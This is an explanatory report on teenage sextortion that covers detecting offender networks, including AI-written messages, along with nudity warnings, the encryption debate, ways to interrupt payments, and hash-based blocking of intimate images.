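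### Are AI-run accounts easier to spot?

Automation could make offenders harder to recognise from their wording. In a statement on the Australian findings, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said investigators kept seeing the same scripts and images in different sextortion cases. Platforms can search for those, but a language model can phrase every message differently, and a search for known wording would miss such messages.

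A detector that judges the direction of a conversation may lose much less. The test by Adnan and colleagues included 18 scams written by ChatGPT. The detector caught all 18, and the only two scams it missed were real ones. This suggests that varied wording alone does not hide the sender's aim, although 18 conversations is a small sample and those that real offenders produce with AI may be better disguised.

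Large automated operations also leave traces beyond the wording of their messages. One account may be active at all hours or write to far more people than a person could. Thousands of accounts may share devices, internet addresses, photographs or payment details. In July 2024, Meta announced that it had removed about 63,000 Instagram accounts in Nigeria that attempted financial sextortion, including a network of about 2,500 that it linked to around 20 people, or more than 100 accounts per person. Automation would increase that ratio. Most of the offenders had targeted adult men in the United States.

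Timing is a weaker clue, because software can delay its replies. Links between accounts are harder to avoid, since every extra account costs money and reusing equipment links the accounts. A large network that uses AI is therefore probably easier to detect than the wording of its messages would suggest. One person who uses a model to write to a few teenagers from an ordinary phone is harder to detect, because there are no repeated scripts and few linked accounts to serve as evidence instead.

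### Warnings about nude images

Phones can check images for nudity without sending them to a company. Apple's Communication Safety does this, then blurs nude images and shows a warning. Apple turns it on by default for users under 18 in iMessage and FaceTime video messages. Meta also turns on a similar feature for teenagers in Instagram's private messages.

Meta reported in July 2025 that 99% of people kept the Instagram feature on. More than 40% of the blurred images received in June stayed blurred, and about 45% of people who saw a warning before forwarding an image in May decided against it. These figures suggest that a short pause changes behaviour, but Meta did not compare these users with a group that saw no warning. Forwarding a picture is also different from sending one's own to a supposed girlfriend who is asking for it.

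Apple's feature depends on an accurate age for the child and detects nudity but not sextortion threats. In the period eSafety examined, users could not report a threat within iMessage if no nude image had appeared there. This could exclude victims whose offender obtained the picture on another service or lied about having one. Victims who can report may have to send Apple their own intimate image, which few frightened teenagers would want to do.

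Reporting forms matter just as much on other services. Google told the regulator that it received no user reports of child sexual exploitation on Google Messages anywhere in the world during the same six months. The reporting form, which the regulator called long and complicated, is a more likely explanation than an absence of abuse on a service that large.

### The dispute over encryption

NCMEC counted 19% fewer incidents in 2024 and attributes part of the fall to end-to-end encryption, which Meta finished making the default on Facebook Messenger that year. The number of reports fell further, from 36.2 million to 20.5 million, partly because companies had begun to combine related incidents in one report. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million incidents.

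Coffren told AP that offenders tend to move children to less visible services, which makes it very difficult to piece a case together. Thorn (2024) also observed these moves.

Meta replied that it knew of the child safety concerns and waited to introduce the change until it had developed safety features that work with encryption, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel. A company can still limit who contacts a teenager, look for suspicious account behaviour and act on messages that users report. Meta also files more reports to NCMEC than any other company. None of this replaces the ability to check messages that nobody reports, and many victims of sextortion tell no one.

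Privacy advocates such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, object that weaker encryption puts everyone at risk, including children. Encryption protects teenagers from hackers who could steal their pictures and from abusive people who want to monitor them. It also protects those who would be in danger if their sexuality became known.

The advocates believe that scanning messages on the phone before encryption would not solve the problem. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), a group of leading security researchers argued that governments could extend such a system from abuse images to other material, and that criminals could attack it. In 2022, Apple dropped a plan to check photos for known abuse images before people uploaded them to its cloud service.

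False accusations are a further concern. In 2022, the New York Times described a father who photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures as abuse, closed his account, and did not restore it even after the police cleared him. With billions of messages, even a tiny error rate would produce many such cases. A nudity warning that runs on the phone and reports nobody avoids most of this harm and is easier for both sides to accept.

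The 19% fall in reports is weak evidence about sextortion because it covers reports of all kinds, most of which concern abuse images rather than conversations with a child. Reports of financial sextortion rose in the same year. Encryption probably hid some sextortion, but the total can't show how much.

TikTok's experience suggests that other features matter too. In 2025, the service began letting users exchange images in private messages. Reports of financial sextortion on the platform then "skyrocketed", according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel, which cites data that Cybertip.ca shared with AP but gives no figures. TikTok does not encrypt these messages end to end, and it told AP that this makes the platform less attractive to offenders. It also said it reminds users to share images only with people they trust.

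The timing suggests that image messaging contributed to the rise but does not prove it. Sextortion was increasing elsewhere at the same time. Offenders who already met teenagers on TikTok may also have begun to complete the crime there instead of moving to another app, which would increase TikTok's share without adding as many victims. Either way, the lack of encryption did not prevent the rise.

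FRONTLINE concludes that some platforms' steps to increase privacy have made teenagers more vulnerable. This is plausible where those steps stopped a company from running a detector. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because Australian minors often receive threats on Telegram, which encrypts end to end only in its optional secret chats.

Meta has since reversed course on Instagram, announcing in March 2026 that it would remove end-to-end encryption from the service's private messages in May. Encryption on Instagram was optional, so the change affects fewer conversations than the one on Facebook Messenger did. eSafety has urged Meta to start detecting sextortion in Instagram's private messages once encryption is removed. Without such detection, users would lose privacy with little benefit to teenagers. An offender can still ask a teenager to move to an encrypted app, but Meta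 would be able to detect that request and could show a warning.

### Interrupting the payment

A payment company may be the only business that can still intervene at the extraction stage. Thorn found in 2024 that offenders commonly asked for money through Cash App, an American payment app, or in gift cards. Offenders also use money mules' accounts. AP identified three mule accounts at PayPal that offenders in Nigeria had used, and PayPal said it had deleted them shortly after they were created. That was commendably quick, but an offender can still use a mule account that lasts only a few days.

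Sextortion payments are difficult to recognise. Cybertip.ca reports demands ranging from $9, which was all that one young person had in the bank, to $7,500. A transfer of $9 looks like a teenager paying a friend for lunch. The receiving account is easier to recognise because it may collect small sums from many unconnected young people. In 2022, Australian police and the country's financial intelligence agency announced the closure of more than 500 accounts linked to the sextortion of teenagers. The number of closures doesn't show whether fewer teenagers paid afterwards.

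Software that poses as a target could help find accounts used for fraud and blackmail. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model contact 53 Telegram accounts that advertised sexual video chats, a common setting for these crimes. Thirty disclosed at least one payment method. About 42% of the payment details were inside images, where a text-only filter would miss them. Payment companies could use such details to investigate the accounts before more victims paid.

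The people running these accounts were selling a service, however, so they expected to tell customers how to pay. A blackmailer may reveal a payment account only after making a threat. The researchers also checked every message by hand before sending it, which limited how many conversations they could hold. Decoys that posed as children would raise serious legal and ethical problems, and the police should run them rather than a company's fraud department.

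A payment service could also delay a young customer's first transfer to a stranger and show a message about blackmail and helpline details. Adolescents reason better when they have time, so even an hour might help. The message would have to say plainly that the teenager is not in trouble, because someone who sees only a blocked payment might panic about the offender's deadline. Researchers could test the wording safely, but none of the studies discussed here has measured whether such a delay reduces payments or distress.

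### Blocking the image

Besides Report Remove in the United Kingdom, young people can use Take It Down, a free NCMEC service for images of people taken before they turned 18. Both services rely on hashes, short codes calculated from images. Platforms can compare the hashes of new uploads with those on a list and block any match without storing the original picture.

Take It Down calculates the fingerprint on the young person's own device, and the image never leaves it. Report Remove requires the young person to send the image to the IWF, where an analyst confirms that it is illegal before adding its fingerprint to the list. A frightened teenager may prefer Take It Down because nobody looks at the picture, but Report Remove gives platforms more certainty about what they are blocking.

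An ordinary fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms also use "perceptual" fingerprints, which stay similar when an image changes slightly. PDQ, a method that Meta released in 2019, works in these steps:

1. The software shrinks the picture and reduces it to shades of grey.
2. It describes the broad pattern of light and dark with 256 numbers.
3. It replaces each number with a 1 if it is above the middle value and a 0 if it is below, which gives a code of 256 digits.

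Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 digits on average. A platform can treat two pictures as the same if they differ in 31 or fewer. A resized or slightly brightened copy usually stays within that limit, while a heavily cropped one may not. Raising the limit would catch more copies but also block more harmless pictures.

Platforms can use fingerprints to block a known image, including a fake, but this does not stop an offender from making another fake. Fingerprints work only on platforms that take part and can check uploads. A platform cannot compare images in end-to-end encrypted chats with the list of fingerprints, so an offender could still send the image privately to the victim's friends.

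Intimate images can still be removed after someone posts them, and eSafety reports a 98% success rate in getting them taken down. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law separate from the NCMEC service of the same name, has required platforms since May 2026 to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. An image can spread through a school in that time, so there is good reason to register a fingerprint as soon as the threat arrives, before the offender has posted anything.
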